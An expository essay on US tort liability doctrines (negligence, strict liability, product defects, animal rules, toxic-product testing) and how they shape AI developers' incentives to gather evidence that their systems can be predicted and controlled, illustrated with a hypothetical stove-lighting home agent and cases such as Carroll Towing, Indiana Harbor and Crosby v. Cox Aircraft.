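# Predictability in liability law and the incentive to show that AI can be controlled

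## How liability law asks about prediction and control

Liability rules determine who pays when one party's activity harms another. In the United States, the rules for accidents between strangers come mainly from tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes a tort as an act or omission that causes a harm the courts will remedy, usually with money, and explains that state judges have made most of the rules case by case. Several of these rules depend on how well a defendant could predict and control what its technology would do. That gives companies that develop artificial intelligence a financial stake in alignment evidence, meaning the test results, audits, incident records and written safety arguments that bear on whether an AI system does what its developer intends. Good evidence sometimes saves a company money and sometimes leaves it worse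 off than if the evidence didn't exist.

The legal scholar Abungu (2026) describes a hypothetical accident in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step human instruction, runs the thermostats and appliances of a house. While the resident sleeps, the agent switches on the electric stove. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. Suppose the resident sues the developer, and the developer replies that nobody could have predicted the accident.

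If the resident has sued for negligence and the court accepts that reply, the developer has a complete defence. But under another kind of claim, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. This kind of liability covers uncommon activities that stay highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Here the same reply helps the plaintiff. A developer that says no amount of testing could have shown what its agent would do is describing a residual risk, one that remains after all reasonable precautions, and that is a large part of what the plaintiff has to prove.

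The reply has two readings, though, and only one of them is a confession. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that judges often follow, requires the risk itself to be "foreseeable and highly significant", in the text that Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces for its students. If the developer means that nobody could have suspected such agents of starting fires at all, the reply helps it under both rules. If it means that everybody knows these agents occasionally do something harmful, and nobody can say what or when, the reply is worth little in negligence and does real damage under strict liability. (A household agent in millions of homes might escape strict liability anyway, because the activity must also be an uncommon one.)

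By contrast, proof that care can control a risk can help a defendant avoid strict liability. The Illinois Courts' notes on strict liability cite a 1986 federal appeals case about sandblasting, *Anderson v. Marathon Petroleum*. The plaintiff lost on strict liability because he had not shown that a serious risk of injury remains even when sandblasters take care.

### Negligence and the cost of care

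Negligence is liability for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Suppose an AI agent heats a stove while nobody is awake, and a resident is injured in the fire that follows. To win a negligence claim, the resident must ordinarily prove four elements. The first is that the developer owed the resident a duty of care. The second is that the developer breached that duty, say by letting the agent use the stove while everyone slept. The third is that the breach caused the injury, which requires both that the fire would not have happened without the breach and that the breach led to the injury directly enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. The fourth is that the resident suffered damage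 of a kind that courts compensate.

The best-known account of breach comes from Judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke away from a pier in New York, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and later invented a story to explain his absence. Had he been aboard, he would have found the leak, and two tugs with pumps were near enough to keep her afloat. Was the owner at fault for leaving her empty? Hand answered with three quantities: the probability that a barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if

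B < P × L.

Hand applied the formula without using figures. He pointed to the short January days and the haste of a wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges, and held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours.

Suppose the agent controlling the stove starts a fire in one home out of 50,000 each year, and the average fire does $400,000 of harm. The expected harm is $8 per home per year. Requiring the resident to confirm on a phone before any burner heats up would cut the rate to one in 200,000 and the expected harm to $2. This step averts $6 of harm, so if it costs $3 per home in engineering and annoyance, a developer that leaves it out is negligent. Paying a person to watch each kitchen overnight might remove the remaining $2, but it would cost $500 a home, and no court would call a developer careless for not doing it. A developer that installs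 the phone step therefore owes nothing in negligence for the fires that still occur, and the victims bear the remaining $2 of expected harm, whereas under strict liability the developer would bear it.

The weak point is P, the probability of harm. Jurors have to judge it as it looked before the accident, from what the developer knew or should have known. If the developer can persuade them that the risk then seemed to be one in 50 million, the expected harm drops below a cent and the $3 precaution looks excessive. A developer that runs the tests and discovers the true rate in effect commits itself to spending the $3. Ignorance helps only so far, because the "should have known" standard expects a reasonable developer to look for dangers as well as avoid those it has found. Industry practice limits it further. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung,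 2024) points out that courts treat a failure to follow safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Skipping a test therefore becomes riskier once competitors run it.

Courts also consider prediction at two points in a negligence case besides breach, where they call it foreseeability. They ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have anticipated this kind of harm. In most states, judges consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty, although some states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have dropped it from that decision. Juries consider it when they decide the scope of liability, also called proximate cause, by asking whether the injury is of the same general kind as the risks that made the conduct careless.

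How foreseeable an accident seems depends on how broadly one describes it. The resident's lawyers will say that an agent that controls appliances might start a fire. The developer's lawyers will say that this model, after this update, read a calendar entry about dinner as an instruction to preheat. Both descriptions can be true, but the fire is far easier to foresee under the first. At the breach stage, courts tend to use the broad description. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk, and one flattens a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed others to the same range of dangers. At the scope-of-liability stage, juries look more closely at the particular injury, and a strange enough chain of events can defeat the claim. How broadly courts should describe the misbehaviour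 of AI systems is still disputed.

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, under a section of the civil code reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The same section lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability, so a developer might still have a defence if nobody could have foreseen what the system did.

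### Defective products

Product liability is the most familiar form of strict liability. The plaintiff has to show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when it left the seller, and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to show that the seller was careless. One reason courts give for strict liability is that a business can usually absorb or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), the shift to strict liability began in the 1960s and made it substantially easier for injured people to recover damages, though many states have passed limits on it since the 1980s.

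Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from its design, such as a cracked thermostat in a stove. A design defect is present in every unit because the design itself is too dangerous. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk or how to avoid it. Since every home runs a copy of the same model, an agent that lights stoves at night looks like a design defect, and Ramakrishnan classifies flagrant model malfunctions that way.

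The classification matters because product liability is least strict for design defects. For several decades a maker could be liable for a dangerous design regardless of care. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* recounts that in 1998 the American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, recommended a "risk-utility" test closer to negligence. Under that test the plaintiff typically has to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Evidence of control can therefore help the plaintiff. If the developer's engineers built a prototype that reliably refuses to heat an empty kitchen, but the company shipped the ordinary version, the plaintiff can point to the prototype as the alternative design. Some courts still ask what an ordinary consumer would expect, and a person asleep upstairs expects the stove to stay off, regardless of what the developer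 could predict.

It is still unclear whether any of this applies to AI. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that the few courts to consider software had mostly declined to call it a product unless it was part of a physical one. In 2026 Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly settled the question. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, would declare frontier models to be products.

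### What an accident proves, and what a company knew

Control also matters when the plaintiff has no direct proof of carelessness. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence from the accident alone. In its traditional form, the doctrine requires that the accident be of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, and that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever did the damage. The textbook case is a barrel that rolls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. A developer that runs the stove agent on its own servers, sets its permissions and can halt it at any moment is in a position much like the warehouse owner's. A developer that handed the model to an appliance company, which then retrained it, can argue that the negligence may have been the appliance company's. So a company that convincingly shows it can control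 its AI may strengthen the inference of negligence against itself.

Ramakrishnan would have courts apply a similar inference whenever a model clearly malfunctions, so that a plaintiff could reach the jury on the model's behaviour alone. In a stronger version, the burden of proof would shift to the developer, which would lose unless it proved that it had taken care. Test records would then be much more valuable to a careful developer, because it would have little other evidence of its care.

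Records can also expose a company to punitive damages, which courts may award on top of compensation, usually for conscious disregard of a known risk. For example, an internal log from the spring before the fire might show that the agent switched on burners in empty kitchens in three test runs out of a thousand. If the company shipped the agent anyway and did nothing, the log disproves the claim that nobody could have predicted the fire and shows that the company knew of the risk. But the same log is probably the company's best evidence in its defense if it added the phone confirmation the following week.

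### Four kinds of uncertainty

"Nobody could have predicted it" conflates several claims that need different evidence. Predicting a single act, such as this agent lighting this stove tonight, is often impossible for a system that responds to whatever its users and surroundings present. Predicting a rate of failure is easier. With the figures above, a developer could predict about twenty fires a year in a million homes without the phone step and about five with it, even if the developer could not predict any individual fire.

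Controlling a system is different from predicting it. Controllability is how far the developer or operator can keep the system behaving as intended, and stop or correct it when it doesn't. A timer that cuts the power after a kitchen has been empty for ten minutes works whatever the agent was trying to do, so its designer doesn't need to foresee the agent's decisions. A company may also know its system's failure rate precisely but have no way to lower it, and may be reluctant to admit this when residual risk is at issue.

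Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, distinguish predicting what a court will do from predicting how a machine will behave. They argue that some AI systems cause harms that are not foreseeable in the legal sense, and that uncertainty about how courts would handle such cases makes the risks of investing in AI incalculable. They propose a guarantee fund, at least partly financed by industry, for victims whom litigation cannot help. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and note that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair. A developer could therefore be unable to estimate its liability costs even if its system is well controlled and has a stable failure rate.

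An insurer can cover acts it can't predict individually if the failure rate holds steady. At five fires a year per million homes and $400,000 a fire, the expected yearly loss is $2 per home. If the fires are independent, the yearly count for a million homes will typically differ from five by about two. For ten million homes, it will typically differ from fifty by about seven, which is proportionally much smaller. An insurance premium is the sum of the expected loss, the insurer's expenses, and a risk load, which compensates the insurer for uncertainty about losses and for the chance that many customers have losses at once.

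AI agents could carry a high risk load even where their average record is good. One faulty update might reach a million kitchens on the same night, so the fires would no longer be independent. New goods also have no accident history from which to estimate a rate, a problem that *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* raises about innovation generally. Ramakrishnan adds that general-purpose models have so many possible misuses that developers struggle to foresee or insure against them. Evidence that failures are rare, independent and occur at a steady rate should lower the premium, even if nobody can explain any individual failure. But the insurer has to believe the evidence, and the developer has to be willing to create a record that a plaintiff's lawyer may later read to a jury. The question for any actual case is therefore how much commercial value the evidence of control had for the company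 that held it.

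## Blasting, chemical shipments, aircraft and animals: what makes an activity abnormally dangerous

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868. The defendants, who owned a mill, built a reservoir over a disused mine. Water seeped into the old shafts and spread to the plaintiff's working mine, causing extensive damage. The mill owners were held liable even though, according to Casemine, they had not known about the shafts. Under the rule in the House of Lords' *Rylands v Fletcher*, someone who collects on his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth, in the extract printed in E-Law Resources' *Rylands v Fletcher*, said that such a person is responsible "however careful he may have been".

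New York eventually adopted a similar rule for blasting. From 1893 its courts held a blaster strictly liable only when the explosion threw debris onto a neighbour's property. A neighbour whose walls cracked from the shock alone had to prove negligence. The state's highest court abandoned that distinction in *Spano v. Perini* (1969), one of the decisions in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*. Contractors digging a tunnel for the city had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a Brooklyn garage. The garage's owner blamed them for wrecking it but did not try to prove negligence.

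Chief Judge Fuld held that she did not need to. Blasting carries a substantial risk however careful the blaster is, so the only question was whether the blaster or the neighbour should bear the cost. He drew on an older case about a gunpowder store that exploded. The court in that case reasoned that if "the greatest degree of care and vigilance" could not prevent the explosion, that showed how dangerous the store was.

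### The six factors and the two-part test

The American Law Institute's first Restatement, in 1938, applied strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, whose serious risks even the utmost care could not eliminate. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second), published in 1977, replaced this with six factors for a court to weigh:

- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm to other people or their property;
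- (b) a likelihood that any harm would be severe;
- (c) a risk that reasonable care cannot remove;
- (d) how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- (e) how inappropriate the activity is to the place where it happens;
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Factor (c) concerns control. On its face, it is easier for a plaintiff to satisfy than the 1938 wording, because a plaintiff can meet it even if a precaution would work, as long as that precaution costs too much to be reasonable. In practice, courts have since found very few activities abnormally dangerous. *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, attributes this partly to William Prosser, who led the drafting. He invited judges to spare activities that a community finds valuable, and he added a comment that reasonable precautions can make most ordinary activities entirely safe.

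Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) keeps only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone uses reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A defendant can therefore avoid strict liability by showing either that reasonable care controls the risk or that the activity is common.

### The leaking tank car

The best-known application of the six factors is federal appeals judge Posner's (1990) opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* On January 2, 1979, the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics and acrylic fibres, is flammable and highly toxic. A week later, workers in a rail yard just south of Chicago saw fluid gushing from the car's bottom outlet, where the lid had broken.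 They needed two hours to stop the leak.

About 3,000 people had to leave their homes for a few hours, according to the trial judge, Moran (1987). Up to 4,000 gallons had escaped. The state ordered the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, the small company that ran the yard, to clean up. The cleanup cost the railroad $981,022.75, and it sued Cyanamid for that money, claiming negligence and strict liability.

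Moran awarded the full sum on strict liability. According to Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, Moran gave most weight to the location, because the yard adjoined a residential area. He also thought that care could not eliminate the risk of a spill, and that shipping acrylonitrile was uncommon because very few companies did it.

Posner reversed the ruling. He began with factor (c) and treated negligence as the normal rule. If reasonable care can prevent a type of accident, the threat of a negligence suit is enough to make companies careful, so courts don't need a stricter rule. But some accidents happen despite all reasonable care, and the way to reduce those is to move the activity, change it or do less of it. Strict liability gives a company a financial reason to consider such changes, whereas negligence gives it none if it is already careful.

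His example was an 1822 case in which a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd rushing to help him trampled the crop. The balloonist had not been careless, because nobody at the time could land a balloon precisely, but he could have flown somewhere less crowded.

Suppose a demolition firm earns $1,000 more on a job by using dynamite than by using a wrecking ball, and that even careful blasting does an expected $1,500 of damage to the neighbours. Under negligence, a firm that blasts carefully pays for none of the damage, so it uses dynamite. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the $1,500, which is $500 more than it gains from dynamite, so it uses the wrecking ball.

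Posner found no comparable reason for strict liability in the tank car case. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a properly maintained valve, so the leak must have come from carelessness by the car's owner, by Cyanamid, by the railway that hauled the car or by the plaintiff itself. Moran had written that moving large quantities of anything inevitably risks derailment or other calamity. Posner called this "a truism: anything can happen" and asked instead how likely a carefully maintained car was to spill. He judged the danger negligible. He also did not think that moving the activity would help, because American railways converge on large cities and a detour can mean a longer trip on worse track.

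He also thought the railroad had sued the wrong kind of company. He wrote that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities", and the relevant activity was transporting acrylonitrile, not making or shipping it. A manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in someone else's hands, even if it could foresee the danger. Later courts have often repeated this point, as a federal court in Missouri did in a 2019 herbicide case.

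Posner based his finding that care could control the risk mainly on what the plaintiff had failed to show and on published studies of rail transport, not on any safety record of Cyanamid's. The finding did not settle the railroad's negligence claim. Sykes reports that when the case went back to the trial court, Cyanamid offered some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car, and the court refused to rule for the railroad on negligence without a trial. When several companies handle a dangerous thing in turn, a victim may be able to show that care would have prevented the accident but not which company failed to take it.

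Sykes also makes the more basic objection that a large residual risk makes the choice of rule more important but doesn't by itself show that the injurer should pay. Victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves, for instance by living further from a rail yard. Strict liability suits the balloon case because no gardener in New York would have planted differently to avoid damage from balloons. Sykes still thought the outcome in *Indiana Harbor* was sensible. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) blames the opinion for discouraging courts from classifying any activity as abnormally dangerous.

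### Aircraft: safer, or just more common?

Aircraft moved out of strict liability as flying became safer, so they are the obvious test of whether a technology can come under a more lenient liability rule by becoming controllable. In 1922 a national commission on uniform state laws proposed a statute making aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, and 23 states adopted it. The 1938 Restatement took the same view, because even the best aeroplane was "so incapable of complete control" that it might crash despite every precaution.

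By 1943 the commission had withdrawn its statute as obsolete. The number of states with the strict rule for owners fell to 18 by 1945 and to six by 1987. Judges also retreated from strict liability where no statute applied. *Crist v. Civil Air Patrol* describes how New York's courts turned away from an earlier decision that had treated a crash as a trespass and imposed liability without negligence.

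In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), the Washington Supreme Court considered whether strict liability applies when an aircraft damages property on the ground. A small plane ran out of fuel over Seattle in December 1984 and came down on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage, doing $3,199.89 of damage. Crosby won on strict liability at trial. Justice Callow, writing for five of the nine judges, reversed the ruling and required proof of negligence.

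He worked through the six factors. He agreed that a crash could do great harm, but said that flying was far safer than driving, and that heavy regulation and steady technical improvement meant due care could sufficiently reduce the risk to people on the ground. He also called aviation a matter of common usage, appropriate over populated areas and valuable to the community. Because so many reasons supported the same result, the opinion doesn't show directly whether control or common usage decided the outcome.

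A side issue in the case is more informative. Crosby argued that test flights, at least, should carry strict liability. The plane had a newly converted engine and a fuel system that federal regulators had not yet certified. Very few people fly planes with uncertified fuel systems, so common usage was a weak reason to reject his argument. Callow instead pointed to control, reasoning that federal rules covered the design and testing of modified aircraft and that Crosby had not shown that a high degree of risk remained despite care. The dates also slightly support this reading, because the commission gave up its statute before civilian flying expanded after the war.

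Other evidence suggests that safer flying was not enough to end strict liability for ground damage. Brachtenbach's dissent in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* recounts that a 1964 American Law Institute draft would have required negligence except for abnormally dangerous flights. The Institute rejected the draft, although its members knew how much safer flying had become. They thought that a rare crash was still grave, that people on the ground could do nothing to avoid one, and that few people operate aircraft. Section 520A of the Restatement (Second) therefore kept strict liability for ground damage. Callow found no case that relied on that section.

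Brachtenbach also disputed the evidence of control. He wrote that the majority's technical information did not come from the trial record, and that its statistics mixed small private planes with scheduled airlines. General aviation, which covers most private flying, had an accident rate more than six times that of the scheduled airlines, so combining the two gave owners of small planes the benefit of the airlines' better safety record. The general aviation rate barely fell, from 9.86 accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 1980 to 9.56 in 1984.

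He was also unpersuaded by the argument that flying is a matter of common usage. Many people ride in elevators, but few operate them, and he thought the same was true of planes. Ten years earlier, the same court had held that crop dusting was not a matter of common usage, although 287 aircraft were spraying large parts of the Yakima Valley.

Common usage alone can keep a dangerous activity from counting as abnormally dangerous, as it does with driving. Posner defended this factor partly as a rough sign of control, since people are unlikely to take up an activity on a huge scale if it is very dangerous and nobody knows how to make it safer. Sykes replied that being uncommon is no sign that an activity is undesirable, and gave reservoirs and construction blasting as examples. Shavell (2024) would abolish the requirement that the activity be uncommon. He traces it to the first Restatement, whose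 drafters appear to have invented it.

Aircraft are therefore only a partial example of better control leading to a milder liability rule. Courts probably would not have dropped strict liability while planes still crashed regularly. But flying also became more common as it became safer, and under the Restatement (Third) common usage alone would have been enough for the milder rule.

### Who ought to pay when everyone was careful

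Posner and Sykes both ask which rule will prevent accidents at the lowest cost. An older justification is that people who create an unusual danger for their own benefit ought to pay for the harm it does. *National Steel Service Center v. Gibbons*, a case about a railway carrying propane, quotes the Restatement (Second)'s view that the enterprise must "pay its way". A comment in the Restatement (Third), included in Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability*, describes blasting in similar terms. The blaster chooses to blast for its own benefit and knows the dangers, while the typical victim merely owns property nearby.

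Brachtenbach thought this settled Crosby's case. He borrowed a distinction from a law professor named Vold. Drivers on a highway all benefit from it and all endanger one another, so it is fair to make an injured driver prove negligence. A homeowner under a flight path bears the risk without taking part in the flight, so the pilot should pay even without proof of negligence. Brachtenbach added that the lawsuit could easily cost more than the roof, because to recover $3,199.89 Crosby would now have to prove who was at fault in a dispute between the aircraft's owner and the supplier of a fuel valve, with experts on both sides.

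Evidence of control matters less on this view. If planes crash half as often, the economic case for strict liability is weaker, but the people on the ground have no more say than before. *Just Strict Liability* goes further and argues that people commit a wrong when they hand over their dealings with others to something that cannot notice those others and adjust as a human would. It puts dynamite and algorithms in the same category. A driver whose car assists her would be liable only for negligence, while the user of a driverless car would be strictly liable even if the car were efficient and low-risk. A company could avoid strict liability only by leaving a person in control, not by proving a low failure rate.

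The company can't use its safety record to change the rule, but it still has a financial reason to be safe, because under strict liability every accident it prevents is one it doesn't have to pay for.

### Animals, and what their keepers know

The rules on animals also distinguish between whole classes, but they add a test of knowledge. Under the Restatement (Third), the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it does. An animal is wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The keeper of a tiger therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that this tiger has been gentle for ten years.

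The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if he knows, or has reason to know, that the animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and only if those tendencies cause the harm. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence.

In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a 2015 Washington appeals case in Open Casebook's collection, the injured man's claim depended entirely on strict liability. Rodney MacHugh kept a young ram on the land of his friend Jay Rhodes, who was 82. The ram was friendly for weeks, but after MacHugh put ewes in the pasture, it knocked Rhodes down and butted him for as long as half an hour. Rhodes spent 16 days in hospital with injuries that included a concussion and broken ribs. He refused to accuse his friend of negligence and argued instead that keepers of rams should always be strictly liable, because everyone knows rams are dangerous.

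The court disagreed. Rams are more dangerous than ewes, but that danger is normal for rams, and it comes from the same temperament that makes them useful for breeding. Rhodes lost because nobody claimed that MacHugh knew of anything unusual about this ram.

The rule rewards ignorance to some extent. In the Restatements, a person has "reason to know" something if the facts he already has point to it. Unlike the "should have known" standard in negligence, this standard doesn't penalise a keeper for failing to investigate his animal's temper. A keeper who investigates and finds a vicious streak becomes liable for any harm that results from it, even if he takes every precaution.

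Negligence closes much of the gap. A keeper must take precautions suited to the general character of the animal, so the owner of a ram needs a better fence than the owner of a ewe, even if he has noticed nothing dangerous about that particular ram. Keepers also find it hard to claim they didn't know an animal was dangerous. Plaintiffs usually prove knowledge indirectly, from an earlier attack, a neighbour's complaint or the keeper's own precautions, such as a muzzle or a warning sign. Unfortunately, a keeper who puts up a sign to protect visitors may therefore be creating evidence against himself.

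How much a keeper gains from knowing that an animal is dangerous also depends on what he can do about it. MacHugh testified that he had owned as many as three mean rams and that such animals "go real quick" from his farm. A keeper loses little by getting rid of a bad ram, and doing so ends both the danger and the liability. A keeper with one very valuable animal and no way to calm it has more reason to avoid finding out whether it is dangerous. The Restatement suggests that courts could reduce this incentive by imposing strict liability on keepers of unusually dangerous breeds or sexes, regardless of what the individual keeper knew. Rhodes asked the court to do this for rams, and it declined.

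### What one company's evidence can achieve

Courts judge whether an activity as a whole is abnormally dangerous, so a company can prove it was careful and still be held liable. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a woman died when gasoline from a tanker exploded. The defendants presented evidence of careful inspection, maintenance and operation. The jury apparently accepted it, and the negligence claim failed. The Washington Supreme Court still held the defendants strictly liable because it considered hauling gasoline by road abnormally dangerous, even when done carefully.

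Company records are also less likely to reach the judge when the question is whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Many courts treat this as a question of law and answer it from general facts about the activity. Posner wrote that such facts usually come from books and other documents not prepared for the lawsuit. He thought a court could hold a hearing on disputed facts if necessary, but he knew of no reported case of a court doing so.

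Courts sometimes treat a different method as its own class of activity. In 1984 the Washington court declined to apply strict liability to natural gas in underground pipes, which it considered less dangerous than gasoline on a highway. Courts are less likely to create a separate class for a better-run version of the same method. Callow's refusal to separate test flights from other flights shows that they may reject finer divisions, whether those would single out safer or riskier versions of an activity.

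When a class of activity moves from strict liability to negligence, every company in it benefits. Suppose ten equal companies each make 10,000 hazardous shipments a year, and each shipment causes an expected $200 of harm even with reasonable care. Leaving aside legal fees and mistaken verdicts, strict liability costs each careful company $2 million a year more than negligence would. If research costing $5 million a year led courts to reclassify the activity, the industry would save $20 million a year. But a company that funded the research by itself would lose $3 million a year, while each of its nine rivals would gain $2 million.

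Trade associations are well suited to this, and several chemical industry groups filed briefs supporting Cyanamid. Boeing was large enough to care about the rule for all aircraft, and it filed a brief in the dispute over Crosby's garage roof.

If better engineering cuts the residual harm from $200 to $2 a shipment, strict liability costs a careful company only $20,000 a year more than negligence. Posner made this point to the chemical industry groups, which had predicted "devastating" effects from strict liability. If care prevents nearly all spills, he reasoned, the extra insurance should cost little. So the companies that gain most from persuading a court that care controls the risk are those whose residual risk is still high. Evidence of control from an industry seeking milder liability therefore deserves some suspicion. The dispute has already reached AI. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am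 Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that some uses of AI meet the six-factor test, while Ramakrishnan prefers negligence.

Courts are also slow to reclassify activities. New York took 76 years to abandon its 1893 rule on blasting. In aviation, 65 years passed between the 1922 proposal for strict liability and the decision in Crosby's case, and the Restatement still recommended strict liability then. Legislatures can act faster, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1957, but a company can't count on that. If it discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a dollar of liability saved 30 years from now is worth about six cents today. Preventing accidents under strict liability saves money much sooner. A company that halves the harm it causes this year roughly halves what it owes for this year's accidents, and its rivals get none of the saving.

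## Toxic products and the decision whether to test

Preventing an injury saves a company money only if the victims could have made the company pay for it. Victims have to show what hurt them, which is easy when a tank car leaks in front of a yard crew but much harder when a worker develops cancer twenty years after breathing a chemical, because many other things cause cancer. The best evidence would often be a test of the chemical, and the manufacturer may be the only party likely to run one.

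The legal scholar Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that this gives manufacturers a good reason not to test. She distinguishes two reasons why nobody may know whether a chemical is harmful. Some questions are beyond what scientists can test. For example, to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, they would have to feed it to three million animals and keep three million more for comparison. Other questions are open only because nobody has paid for an ordinary experiment.

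Courts generally make the plaintiff bear both kinds of uncertainty. She must show that the product more likely than not caused her illness, so she needs some research linking the chemical to illnesses like hers. Some courts also require epidemiology, the study of disease in human populations.

A manufacturer that tests its products can't count on that to protect it from liability. Some states excuse it for hazards that the best research of the time could not have revealed, but others don't, and the plaintiff usually chooses where to sue. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short of the best, the manufacturer loses this defence, and the plaintiff can use the manufacturer's research against it.

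In 1984 the National Research Council reported that about 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. Wagner examined 43 chemicals covered by a federal disclosure law. The number of epidemiological studies of a chemical correlated strongly with the number of published court decisions about it (0.94). The number of patents mentioning a chemical had almost no correlation with the number of long-term animal studies (0.09).

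Wagner takes the first result as a sign that research leads to lawsuits, but lawsuits also prompt research, as they did for the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. Her 43 chemicals were also not a random sample. The figures fit her theory but don't show why manufacturers left so much untested, and company documents are better evidence of that.

### Asbestos and the Dalkon Shield

In the 1930s, the investors who funded animal studies of asbestosis, a lung disease, kept ownership of the findings until they agreed to disclose them. Executives at Johns-Manville, a leading asbestos manufacturer, adopted a policy of not telling sick employees exactly what was wrong with them because they feared compensation claims and lawsuits. The first plaintiff recovered damages from the manufacturers in 1973. Wagner cites an estimate that between 33,000 and 50,000 cases had followed by 1987.

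A debt due decades later costs a company little today, so concealment could look profitable even to executives who expected the truth to come out. Ramakrishnan notes that workers with cancer could seldom show which manufacturer's asbestos had caused it, so courts eventually loosened the causation requirement radically, sometimes without saying so openly.

The asbestos companies mostly hid what they knew, so the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive made by A.H. Robins, is a clearer example of a company delaying tests. Robins waited until eight months after launch to start a two-year study on baboons. One of eight baboons died and three of ten suffered a perforated uterus, but Robins never gave doctors the results. Almost three years after sales began, the project's coordinator wrote that it was "about time" to collect data on how conditions in the womb affected the device.

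Employees also worried that the device's string could carry bacteria into the womb. A staff scientist examined 303 used strings and found defects in 268 of them. His superior later swore that the company had no written record of the examinations or the results. According to a lawyer for the plaintiffs, Robins kept its officials from knowing what its legal team was learning, so that the officials could testify that they had no evidence the Shield was worse than its competitors.

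The strategy eventually failed. A California court found substantial evidence that Robins had consciously decided not to test. A Kansas court awarded punitive damages in 1987, citing unfavourable studies that the company had dropped or concealed and hundreds of documents it had burned. By then, estimates of serious injuries had reached the tens of thousands.

So ignorance and concealment delayed the cost to these companies but did not remove it. These companies may not be typical, though, because if a company never tests its product and nobody else connects the product to any illness, no lawsuit exposes its memos.

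### When not testing is cheaper

Suppose a company is about to sell a product that has a hidden fault with probability 10 percent. If the fault is there, it will do $200 million of harm. A test costing $1 million would certainly find it, and a fix costing $30 million would remove it completely. A company that tests always pays for the test and has a one in ten chance of having to pay for the fix, so its expected cost is

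$1m + 10% × $30m = $4m.

The test prevents an expected $20 million of harm, so it is clearly worth running. Whether the company runs the test depends on how much of that $20 million it would otherwise have to pay.

If the company is strictly liable and every victim can prove causation, not testing costs it the full $20 million. It therefore tests out of self-interest, without being ordered to.

Now suppose the rule is negligence, and 70 percent of claims fail because courts accept that nobody could have foreseen the fault. Not testing then costs the company $6 million. It still tests, but testing saves it $2 million instead of $16 million. A test costing more than $3 million would no longer be worth buying.

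Finally, suppose victims can also prove causation only half the time. Not testing now costs the company $3 million, which is $1 million less than testing. It saves this money by exposing other people to an expected $20 million of harm. Neither obstacle alone would have stopped the company from testing, because it tests as long as victims have at least a 20 percent chance of recovering. Together, the obstacles reduce that chance to 15 percent.

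Wagner cites an economic analysis by Shavell that reached a similar result. If courts judge a company's care by what it actually knew, information can have negative value to the company, and the company will refuse even a free test. Shavell also argued that strict liability would lead companies to acquire the right amount of information. Wagner objects that Shavell assumed plaintiffs could get evidence of causation elsewhere.

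### Making ignorance expensive

Courts can treat the failure to test as careless in itself, although the example assumes that they don't hold it against the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a company that skips a $1 million test with an expected benefit of many times that amount has been careless, even if no competitor runs the test.

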